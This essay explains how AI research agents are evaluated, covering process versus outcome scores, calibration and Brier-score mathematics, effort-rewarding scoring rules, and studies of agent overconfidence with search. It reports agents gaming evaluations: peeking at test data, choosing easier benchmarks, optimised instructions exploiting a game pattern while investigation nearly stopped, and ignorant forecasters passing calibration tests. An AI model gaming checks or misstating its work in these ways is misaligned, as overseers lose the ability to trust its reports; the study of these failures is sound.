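# Judging AI research agents by how they investigate

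## What can a research agent be judged on?

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question in many steps on its own, planning, searching, reading pages or running analyses, and then reporting what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such systems, often under the name "deep research". Each is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, inside a program that gives it tools such as a search engine. An ordinary chatbot with web access typically answers from a quick search, while a research agent searches again when the first results leave gaps. According to the MiroMind Team's *MiroEval* (2026), a test suite for these systems, people increasingly use them in finance, healthcare and legal analysis. Scientists use them too, and the more than 2,400 test problems in the Allen Institute for AI's *AstaBench* (2025) give an idea of the range: understanding the literature,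 writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a project from start to finish.

Here, "overseer" means anyone who judges a research agent's work, whether that is the developer testing it before release, the firm using it, or the person reading its report. An overseer can judge the agent's answer, its stated confidence in that answer, or the record of how it got there. An agent that does well on one of these may still do badly on the others.

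### One question, from plan to report

In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a rule against non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop workers from leaving for a rival. The FTC's *Noncompete Rule* page describes a comprehensive ban on new non-competes, including those for senior executives. The rule became part 910 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, with an effective date of 4 September 2024. Suppose that on 9 February 2026 a personnel manager asks a research agent whether the rule is still in force.

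The correct answer is no, and the rule never took effect. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), the notice that removed the rule from the Code, reports that a federal court in Texas held that the agency had exceeded its authority and set the rule aside. An FTC timeline dates that order to 20 August 2024, two weeks before the rule was due to start, and adds that it stopped enforcement nationwide. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, but the text stayed in the Code until 12 February 2026, three days after the manager's question.

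*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides the work of research agents into five kinds of action: plan, search, read, analyze and synthesize. The plan comes first, and some products show it to the user. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, explains that the user can edit the plan before the research begins. The plan also sets how much effort to spend. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes instructions that assign one agent and three to ten tool calls to a simple factual question, while a complex one may get more than ten agents working in parallel.

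The next things to judge are searching and reading, which are separate acts. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal design in which a search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent needs a second command to fetch a page. So an agent can answer from snippets without opening a page. If it does open one, it may land on a copy of the Code such as CustomsMobile's *§ 910.6*, on a private website that had last checked for updates on 8 February 2026. That copy included the sentence "This part is effective September 4, 2024." An agent that stopped there would tell the manager that the rule is in force.

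Law librarians teach researchers who find a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations to check that it is still current and valid. Georgetown Law Library's *Administrative Law Research Guide* tells them to note the date up to which their copy of the Code is current, then search the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for later changes. The guide also covers citators, databases that list the court decisions and other documents citing a given rule. One of them, KeyCite, flags a regulation when a court has questioned its validity. These checks are needed because even the government's own online edition of the Code, the eCFR, generally runs up to two business days behind, and its editors post notices about court decisions only "in certain situations".

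In this example the court search does nearly all the work. The Federal Register carried no removal of the rule until 12 February, so an agent that read the Code and then looked for a repeal would have found none, and could have reported with some justice that it had double-checked. An agent that also looked for court rulings would have found the Texas order, worked out that the order overrides the text in the Code, and written something like: "No. A federal court set the rule aside in August 2024, before it took effect. Confidence: 95%." (The rule was famous enough that a plain web search might well have turned up the ruling. Most regulations are not.)

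### The answer, the confidence and the trace

An outcome score grades only the final answer or report. For the manager's question, the grader compares "no" with the truth. Longer reports have no single right answer, so graders use a rubric, a list of what a good report on that question should contain. Ai2 has a rubric for every *AstaBench* problem and uses a language model, called an LLM judge, to mark each submission against it. For some other kinds of agent, the outcome is outside the text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing, gives the example of a flight-booking agent, whose outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, whatever the agent has told the user. A research agent usually changes nothing in the world, so its report is the only outcome.

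The second thing to grade is the agent's stated confidence, here 95%. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If the agent is 95% sure and wrong, that may be the one wrong answer in twenty expected at that confidence, so a grader needs many answers to judge calibration.

The trace is the record of the agent's steps: its searches, the pages it opened, the results its tools returned and any reasoning it wrote down. A process score is a grade for how the agent investigated, based on the trace. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* uses notation that makes the difference between process and outcome scores precise. At step *t*, the agent starts from a state *s*ₜ₋₁, which holds its plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. It takes an action *a*ₜ, receives an output *o*ₜ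 and updates the state to *s*ₜ. After the last step, it writes the report *r* from the final state. The trace is the sequence *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂ and so on. A process score depends on this sequence, whereas an outcome score depends only on *r*, which very different sequences can produce.

A process score can reward many qualities, including speed and thrift. For someone who has to rely on the answer, the most important is probably diligence, which means doing the research that the question and its stakes reasonably call for, given what the agent could have known at the time. Stakes matter because the same question can deserve different amounts of work. A student curious about non-compete clauses may need one decent page, whereas an employer about to rewrite a thousand contracts needs the search for court rulings. Considering only what the agent could have known at the time avoids penalizing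 it for missing facts that nobody could yet have found.

### Four cases

An investigation can be careful or careless, and its answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The non-compete rule example covers three. The fourth, careful but wrong, requires a hypothetical case in which the manager asks about a different rule that a court struck down an hour earlier, in a decision not yet in any database. The agent states 95% confidence in all four cases.

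| Case | What the agent does | Its answer | Outcome score | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and right | Reads the Code, checks the Federal Register, searches for court rulings and finds the Texas order | "No" (correct) | High | High |
| Careful and wrong | Makes the same checks on the other rule; the new decision is not yet in any source | "Yes" (incorrect) | Low | High |
| Careless and right | Sees a search snippet about a Florida court ruling against the rule and opens nothing | "No" (correct) | High | Low |
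| Careless and wrong | Opens one copy of the Code and stops at the effective date | "Yes" (incorrect) | Low | Low |

According to the FTC notice, a Florida court did block the non-compete rule, but only for the one company that had sued. An agent that took the snippet as proof that the rule was not in force reached a true answer from a fact that does not support it. If the only ruling against another rule were like the Florida one, the same agent would answer "no" again and be wrong.

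An outcome score separates right answers from wrong ones, but it gives the careless agent with the lucky snippet the same mark as the careful agent that found the Texas order. A process score tells those two apart, but it gives equal marks to the agent that found the order and the careful agent that missed an hour-old decision, though only the first gave its manager good advice. It takes both scores to tell all four cases apart. (Courts have met most of these combinations in disputes over lawyers' research.) The stated confidence adds nothing on a single question, since it is 95% in every row. Over several hundred questions, it would expose a careless agent that is wrong more than one time in twenty, unless the agent had learned to state a lower confidence that fits its record.

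Real traces seldom fit neatly into one row. An agent might check the Federal Register but skip the court rulings, which is a reason to score process on a scale instead of pass or fail. The careless-and-right case also takes subtler forms when agents run their own experiments. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, describes agents that looked at test data during training and chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. Both habits make the result look good, and a reader who sees only the result is unlikely to notice either.

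### Why the choice matters now

Someone has to know the right answer to score an outcome. A lawyer could supply it the same day for the manager's question, but research agents now also take on questions where that is impossible. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked the company's Co-Scientist agent how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched what his team had spent most of a decade working out. Penadés could judge that answer immediately only because his team had already done the work and not yet published it. Anyone else would have faced years of laboratory work to test the explanations. Google DeepMind expects this to become normal, because agents make ideas easy to produce while tests stay slow and expensive, and the gap is widening in most disciplines.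 Getting agents to state well-calibrated confidence on open-ended scientific questions is also an unsolved problem, according to the same article.

An overseer can score an agent's process by reading its trace on the day the report arrives, without waiting for laboratory results. That helps only if the overseer knows what a good investigation of the question looks like, and there is no checklist for investigating superbugs.

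Agents also do more of their work unattended. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. More than half are left unfinished or need help, and someone has to tell these from the completed ones. It is harder to establish how closely users check the output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about one request in three. The figure covers ChatGPT use in general, and it does not show that the other two-thirds went unexamined, since scientists may well check answers elsewhere.

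Many readers never see the agent's trace. The person who orders a report from ChatGPT can open an activity history that shows how the research progressed. That person can also download the report as a Word or PDF file, as OpenAI explains, and a colleague who gets the file by email may have only the text and its links. Yet the 17 US scientists Ai2 interviewed about research agents wanted to check how the agents carry out the work, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), though they set no single limit on what agents may do.

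People who build and test research agents differ over whether to grade the results, the process or both. Anthropic's January 2026 guide favours grading results because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It says it is usually better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". In support of grading the process, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that a mark on the final report cannot show where an investigation first became unreliable, and *TRACE* (2026) warns of a "high-score illusion" when graders ignore how an agent worked. Grading both also has support. *MiroEval* scores results and process separately, and in an earlier post, from June 2025, Anthropic wanted agents to reach the right outcomes "while also following a reasonable process".

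## Can an agent be well calibrated without doing any research?

An agent that gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated when half of the claims are true, even if it has done no research. Meteorologists faced the same problem decades ago when judging rain forecasts, and they worked out most of the mathematics needed to deal with it.

### Two calibrated agents

Suppose an agent assesses *N* claims and gives claim *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being true. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. To measure calibration, a grader groups the claims that received the same probability and works out what share of each group is true. Write *ȳ*(*p*) for that share in the group with probability *p*. The calibration score, as Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, define it, is the average squared gap between the two:

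*K* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *ȳ*(*p*ᵢ))²

A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0. If an agent assigns a probability of 80% to a group of claims and only 60% of them are true, the gap is 0.2, and each of those claims adds 0.04 to the sum.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a different measure in 1950, which compares each probability with the truth about that one claim:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

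Lower scores are better here too. An agent that is certain and right every time scores 0, one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25 whatever the truth is.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) lists as reliability (the calibration score *K*), resolution and uncertainty. With *ȳ* for the base rate, the share of all the claims that are true, the split is:

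*B* = *K* − (1/*N*) Σ (*ȳ*(*p*ᵢ) − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

The middle term is resolution. It is large when the agent's groups differ sharply from the base rate, so that the claims it rates as likely are mostly true and those it rates as unlikely are mostly false. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and equals the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate.

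The split follows from two facts about averages. Within a group, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcomes equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared difference between the stated probability and the group's average outcome. The average variance within groups equals the total variance minus the variance of the groups' averages, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) spells out.

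Suppose two agents assess 1,000 claims, of which 500 are true. One reads nothing and gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. The other researches each claim, then gives 500 of them a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. Of the claims it gave 90%, 450 are true, and of those it gave 10%, 50 are true.

| | Reads nothing, always 50% | Researches, 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0 | 0 |
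| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The second agent's resolution is 0.16 because each of its two groups lies 0.4 from the base rate, and 0.4² = 0.16. Although the two agents have identical calibration, a user would learn a good deal from the second and nothing from the first.

A badly calibrated agent can still be the most useful one. In an example adapted from Foster and Hart's rain forecasts, an agent gives 75% to every true claim and 25% to every false one. Its calibration score is 0.0625, the worst of the three agents, but its Brier score is also 0.0625, which is the best. It separates true claims from false ones perfectly but gives them the wrong probabilities. Anyone who has the record can fix this by reading "75%" as "100%" and "25%" as "0%". Foster and Hart prove that a simple rule can make such corrections as the forecasts come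 in. The rule replaces each forecast with the share of true outcomes among earlier forecasts of the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the full amount of the calibration score. The rule doesn't help the agent that always gives 50%, because that agent gives true and false claims the same number.

### Foster and Vohra's theorem

The 50% agent needed to know only that half the claims were true, and an agent can learn that share from feedback if it stays steady. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved the much stronger result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an opponent who wants the forecasts to fail.

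They treat forecasting as a game against that opponent, whom they call Nature. In each round the forecaster states a probability, Nature picks the outcome, and the forecaster sees it. *Calibration*, a review of the field by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version, in which the forecaster chooses among the probabilities 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1. If Nature had to reveal its plan in advance, including the odds of any dice it meant to roll, the forecaster could work out the chance of a "yes" in each round, state the nearest multiple of 1/*k*, and end up very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every plan it knows in advance, it also has a single randomized strategy that does well against every plan without knowing any of them. For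 any small margin, the chance that the calibration score falls within it eventually comes as close to 1 as one likes.

The proof relies on several assumptions, and Foster and Vohra stress that the forecaster must randomize. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make the answer "yes" whenever the rule gives less than 50% and "no" otherwise, so the forecasts are always on the wrong side. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces this kind of argument to the statistician David Oakes. Nature may react to all earlier rounds, but it cannot see the forecaster's current random draw. The forecaster must also learn each outcome before making the next forecast and must choose from a finite list of probabilities. The second restriction is mild, since many weather forecasters round anyway. The result concerns the long run. *Calibrated Forecasts*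 (Hart, 2022) shows that *m*³ rounds are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/*m*, which means 1,000 rounds for an error of 0.1 and 8,000 for an error of 0.05.

A research agent at work seldom gets that kind of feedback. The personnel manager who asked about non-compete clauses will not report back before the next user's question arrives. Training can provide such feedback, as can any test that reveals the answers along the way. But I don't expect agents to run Foster and Vohra's procedure. The theorem matters more because it implies that an agent can do well on a calibration test while knowing nothing about the subject.

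Stricter checks can catch some ignorant forecasters, but Foster and Vohra report that adding them does not solve the problem in general. If outcomes repeat the pattern no, no, yes, yes, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall and on the odd and even rounds taken separately. A grader who looked only at rounds that follow two noes would catch it, since the answer there is always yes. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomizing forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out, all at once. Sandroni then extended the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test with, say, 95% probability, some ignorant strategy would too.

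There are ways around this. Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, so passing a well-made test without knowledge may take far more computing power than running it. An overseer of research agents can also read their traces, while Sandroni's theorem covers only tests whose sole inputs are the forecasts and the outcomes. The trace of the agent that always gives 50% would show that it ran no searches.

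### Why the Brier score is harder to fool

The best reply to all this is that nobody should grade on calibration alone. Foster and Hart draw that conclusion themselves and recommend the Brier score for identifying experts. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. To see why, suppose an agent believes a claim has probability *q* and states *p*. Its expected penalty is

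*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The second term is zero only when *p* = *q*. So an agent that has done no research cannot improve its expected score by imitating one that has. If it gave 90% to a random half of the claims and 10% to the rest, its expected Brier score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.41.

The first term is the penalty that an honest agent expects, and research reduces it. It is 0.25 at a belief of 50%, and 0.09 at 90% or 10%. Evidence may mislead in a particular case, but better information cannot make the score worse on average. This holds for every proper scoring rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) summarizes the reason, a result by the statistician Leonard Savage that an honest forecaster's expected reward under a proper rule is a convex function of its belief. When beliefs spread out from 50% to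 90% and 10%, the average expected reward therefore rises or stays the same.

The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking of agents that have some resolution, but it will not show the 50% agent to be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split between calibration and the rest of the score to every proper rule. A procedure that is calibrated by Brier's measure is also calibrated by every other proper rule with bounded scores. Foster and Hart also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, another standard measure.

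I think this reply works against the agent that always gives 50%, but resolution measures information regardless of how the agent got it. An agent that remembers the right answer from its training gets the same resolution as one that searched court records for an hour, or one whose careless shortcut happens to work on the test questions. A single Brier score is also hard to interpret. As Foster and Vohra point out, proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one alone, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the outcomes are. A score of 0.20 might come from thorough work on hard questions or lazy work on easy ones. For comparison, the overseer could run the same model on the same questions without its search tool.

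### When research costs more than it earns

In the example, research improves the Brier score by 0.16. Suppose that it also costs the agent something, perhaps because the developer subtracts a small penalty for each search. If the cost per claim comes to 0.10 in score units, research still pays. If it comes to 0.20, the agent does better by giving 50% and moving on, and it stays perfectly calibrated when it does. The threshold drops quickly when the evidence is weaker. Research that only moves the agent from 50% to 60% or 40% gains 0.1² = 0.01. (Skipping such research may be the right decision for the user as well. The trouble comes when the answer is worth more to the user than to the agent's score.)

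Some language models respond to incentives of this sort. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had models play a game in which an agent could keep a small reward or give it up to look up a hidden hazard that threatened another agent. In one experiment, the other agents followed a script and the agent's share of the team's reward varied, so Malenfant could calculate the share above which the lookup benefited the agent itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the hazard when its share was just below that point and always did when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, but it still looked up the hazard in 46% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 98% of such cases, although it understood the payoffs perfectly, and some of its written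 reasoning put the other agent's safety first.

Fable 5 does respond to costs. In the full game, without scripted partners, its lookup rate fell from 56% when lookups were free to 6% at a cost of 0.15. These models also read the payoffs in a prompt and were mostly deciding whether to help someone else, so their situation differs from that of an agent that learns during training what its own searches earn.

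Malenfant also used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, where the hazard was always the option that looked most valuable. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. The results in the original game alone would not have shown that the agent had almost stopped investigating.

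### Scoring rules that pay for effort

Economists have looked for rules that make research worth doing when nobody can observe it. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, Osband (1989) considered a planner who hires a forecaster of unknown expertise. The forecaster can make the forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, but the planner can't verify the cost or the precision. Osband derived contracts that lead the forecaster to do a suitable amount of learning and report an honest forecast. He also found that competition between forecasters is worth much more to the planner than contracts designed to make forecasters reveal their expertise.

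Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, asked which proper rule gives the largest expected gain to a forecaster who does the work, when every score must lie between 0 and 1. Without that limit the question would be meaningless, since one could multiply any score until research paid. Their formula gives the following gains when half of the claims are true:

| Belief after research | Gain under the Brier score | Largest possible gain |
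|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

So in the running example, an agent would research a claim as long as the effort outweighs no more than 0.40 points, instead of 0.16. The rule that achieves this is a simple right-or-wrong mark. The agent gets 1 point if its stated probability is on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise, so it expects 0.5 points without research and 0.9 with it. For other base rates, the rule changes the number of points at stake. If 80% of the claims are true, an agent that goes below 80% gains 1 point when the claim is false and loses 0.25 when it is true, compared with an agent that stays above. The designer needs to know the base rate, but not how informative the research will be.

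The drawback is that the agent no longer has a reason to state its confidence exactly. Liu and Saona give an example in which an agent that is 75% confident earns the same reward whether it reports 60%, 75% or 90%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a stricter rule, such as the Brier score, makes exact reporting the best choice again and hardly weakens the incentive to work. But the reward for exactness is then small too. A designer with a fixed number of points must divide them between effort and exact confidence.

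Long reports raise a further problem because they contain many claims. Li and colleagues became interested in this problem through peer grading, in which students predict the marks that teaching staff will give to another student's work. Suppose the work has *n* parts, and reviewing it properly reveals the true mark for each part with probability 1/*n*. If the teacher averages the prediction scores over all the parts, the incentive to review shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If the student can choose which part will count after doing the review, the incentive does not shrink as *n* grows. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies the case in which students decide separately which tasks to work on. Depending on the tasks, a good rule either adds up the separate scores and caps the total, or gives full marks above a threshold and nothing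 below it.

Other work complicates this. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2021), later a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg let a forecaster buy evidence one piece at a time, like tosses of a biased coin, and derived an index of how large an error each rule leaves. Chen and Yu, in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), found that the Brier score and the logarithmic score are each best in some settings where the designer does not know exactly what the forecaster could learn. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that when evidence arrives over time, the best rule may no longer amount to a reward for guessing right. Research agents gather evidence over time, so the crude rule may not be the best one for them.

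Attitudes to risk also matter. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − the squared error) and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 whether the project succeeds or fails. A sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that, and so might do the research and then hide the result. I don't know how far this applies to AI agents, since it depends on what their training has made them prefer.

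Unlike Osband's planner, a developer who sets both the score and the per-search penalty can raise the score or lower the penalty until the agent gains more from research than it loses. That fixes the incentive only if the developer knows roughly how much research a question warrants. If the penalty is too low, the agent will run unnecessary searches.

### Known answers, and enough of them

All these rules can score a forecast only once the truth is known, which may take years for a question like the one about superbugs. Peer prediction, a branch of the work on scoring rules, doesn't need known answers because it compares several forecasters' reports with one another. I would be wary of relying on it for research agents, because agents built on the same model and using the same search engine are likely to make the same mistakes. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that any of them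 had investigated properly.

Questions with known answers are also of little use in small numbers. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which analyzes luck in forecasting tournaments, finds that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *δ*, the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation of less than *δ*/√*N*. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, their scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes implausible as an explanation. For comparison, the paper's author won one contest by 0.002.

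For the two agents in the example, *δ* is 0.4 and the expected gap in their scores is 0.16. About 25 questions are enough for that gap to reach two standard deviations. If research moved the second agent only to 60% or 40%, the expected gap would be 0.01, and reaching two standard deviations would take about 400 questions. Both question counts assume that the questions are independent; 400 questions about the same court ruling would provide little more evidence than one.

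## Does searching make an agent's stated confidence more reliable?

The agent that always gives 50% is calibrated without doing any research, but real research agents tend to search at length and then state far more confidence than their results justify. Searching usually makes their answers more accurate. Its effect on their confidence is less clear, partly because the calibration table in the most direct study of the question contradicts that study's conclusion.

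### Asking an agent how sure it is

Researchers usually get an agent's confidence by asking for it. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) told search agents to end each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure they were that it was correct. The agent writes this number as ordinary text, so it need not reflect the evidence.

Most studies then compute the expected calibration error. It works like the calibration score *K*, but with five or ten broad bands of confidence and without squaring the gaps, so an error of 0.30 means confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. If an agent is overconfident in every band, its error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't go above 100%, so this error can't exceed the share of the agent's answers that are wrong.

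### How overconfident are agents?

Ou and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. When DeepSeek-V3.1 stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, it was right 53% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did no better in that range. In Murphy's terms, the agents had poor calibration but did have resolution, because their accuracy differed across confidence levels. Below 70% confidence, almost every answer was wrong, while above 95% the agents were right more than twice as often as they were overall. Ou and colleagues used this by making the agent start again whenever its confidence was low. That raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1% with fewer than four attempts per question on average, while a majority vote over ten attempts reached only 47.5%.

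Later models show the same problem. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 questions about Korea and up to ten searches for each. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 46%, but had a calibration error of 32 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less accurate, at 30%, but better calibrated, with an error of 18 points. On a similar Chinese test, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), commercial AI search products had calibration errors between 39 and 65 points.

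Coding agents are overconfident too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each finished solution was to work. The GPT-5.2 Codex reviewer predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated, before starting, how many of 1,140 short Python tasks it would solve, although the overestimate appeared to shrink from one Claude model to the next.

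### The "Look It Up" study

None of these results shows how searching itself affects confidence. Measuring that requires the same model to answer the same questions with and without a search tool. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) made this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and a later revision added the larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main set has 783 questions about facts that predate the models' training cutoffs, such as who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, so a model might remember the answers. Each model answered each question once without search and once with up to two optional searches, and gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A second set has 288 questions about things that had changed since training, such as who holds an office now.

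Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the main question set from 52.3% to 84.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4% to 74.7%. Searching led each model to replace a right answer with a wrong one on only 22 to 33 questions, and to correct a wrong answer on 246 to 309. Many of the remaining errors came from careless queries. For example, on the question about the Open Knowledge Foundation, one model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named the wrong person. On the second set, no model got above 72%, and each answered some questions without searching, even though none of the answers could have been in its memory.

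Kale concludes that search made calibration worse and left every model overconfident. The reported figures are:

| Model | Wrong answers with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.3% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

These numbers can't all be right if the models were overconfident. GPT-5 mini got 15.4% of the questions wrong with search, so if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been 0.154, well below the reported 0.27. The other three models' calibration errors also exceed their error rates. The Brier scores are too high as well. GPT-5 mini's is 0.31 with search, about twice what it would have got by always stating 100%. A model could only score that badly by being underconfident,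 stating low confidence in many right answers.

The rows with and without search may have been swapped. Swapping them back would give figures that fit for the two smaller models, whose accuracy without search is given above. Search would then have improved calibration, from 0.27 to 0.10 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.26 to 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two other tables in the study were swapped, since the revision gives each of these models the outcome counts that the first version gave the other. Without the raw answers, though, a labelling error in the calibration rows is only a guess. The accuracy gains look solid, but the claim about calibration needs other evidence.

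### Other comparisons with and without search

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model: one answering from memory, one told to use a search tool, and one trained to use it. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their accuracy was 15.5%, 34.3% and 43.1% respectively. On the questions that all three got wrong, average confidence also rose, from 88% to 90% and then 95%. When the tool ran code for mathematics problems instead, confidence in wrong answers fell, for example from 97% to 89% on one set.

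The trained search agent was more confident in its wrong answers, but it was probably better calibrated overall because it was right much more often. The version without search was right 15.5% of the time. If its confidence was typically 88%, its calibration error was around 0.7, compared with 0.53 for the search agent. The search agent's remaining mistakes were still harder for users to spot because it stated them with more confidence.

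A better search engine has a similar effect. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents with either a basic keyword search or a stronger modern one over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With the stronger engine, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 15% to 35% and its calibration error fell from 69 to 55 points. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 84% to 90%, much less than its accuracy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also became better calibrated, but the calibration error of OpenAI's o3 rose from 13 to 17 points.

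*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), the largest comparison, had ten models forecast 150 events at five dates each, with and without search, and compared their Brier scores with those of a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcomes. Search improved the overall score of all ten models but made seven of them worse on politics, where GPT-5.2 went from roughly matching the market to falling far behind. The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, so the overall gain doesn't show which of the two improved.

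### Does confidence follow the evidence?

An agent that investigates well should become more confident when it finds good evidence and less confident when its sources conflict. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *NOVA* (2026) by controlling what two small open models read. Each model first saw one passage containing the right answer, then the same passage alongside two others. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence about the same but increased calibration error by roughly a third. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions the models could already answer unaided, and found that misleading passages also raised the models' confidence, even when only part of the material was misleading.

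Xuan and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of negative feedback. Faulty code often crashes, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and its results tend to repeat the words of the query, which can look like support. They add that the agent treats the act of searching as "due diligence", whatever it finds. This fits the finding about irrelevant passages. It is less clear whether fluent writing makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues had another language model write the unhelpful passages, so their experiment can't separate the effect of fluent writing from the effect of more text.

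The agent's own work can also mislead it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent tends to justify actions it has already committed to. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, agents that saw only the task were slightly better at telling successes from failures than agents that reviewed the finished code, though the differences were too small to rule out chance. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs cut Claude's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30. GPT's improvement came mostly from lowering its confidence by about the same amount on good and bad code.

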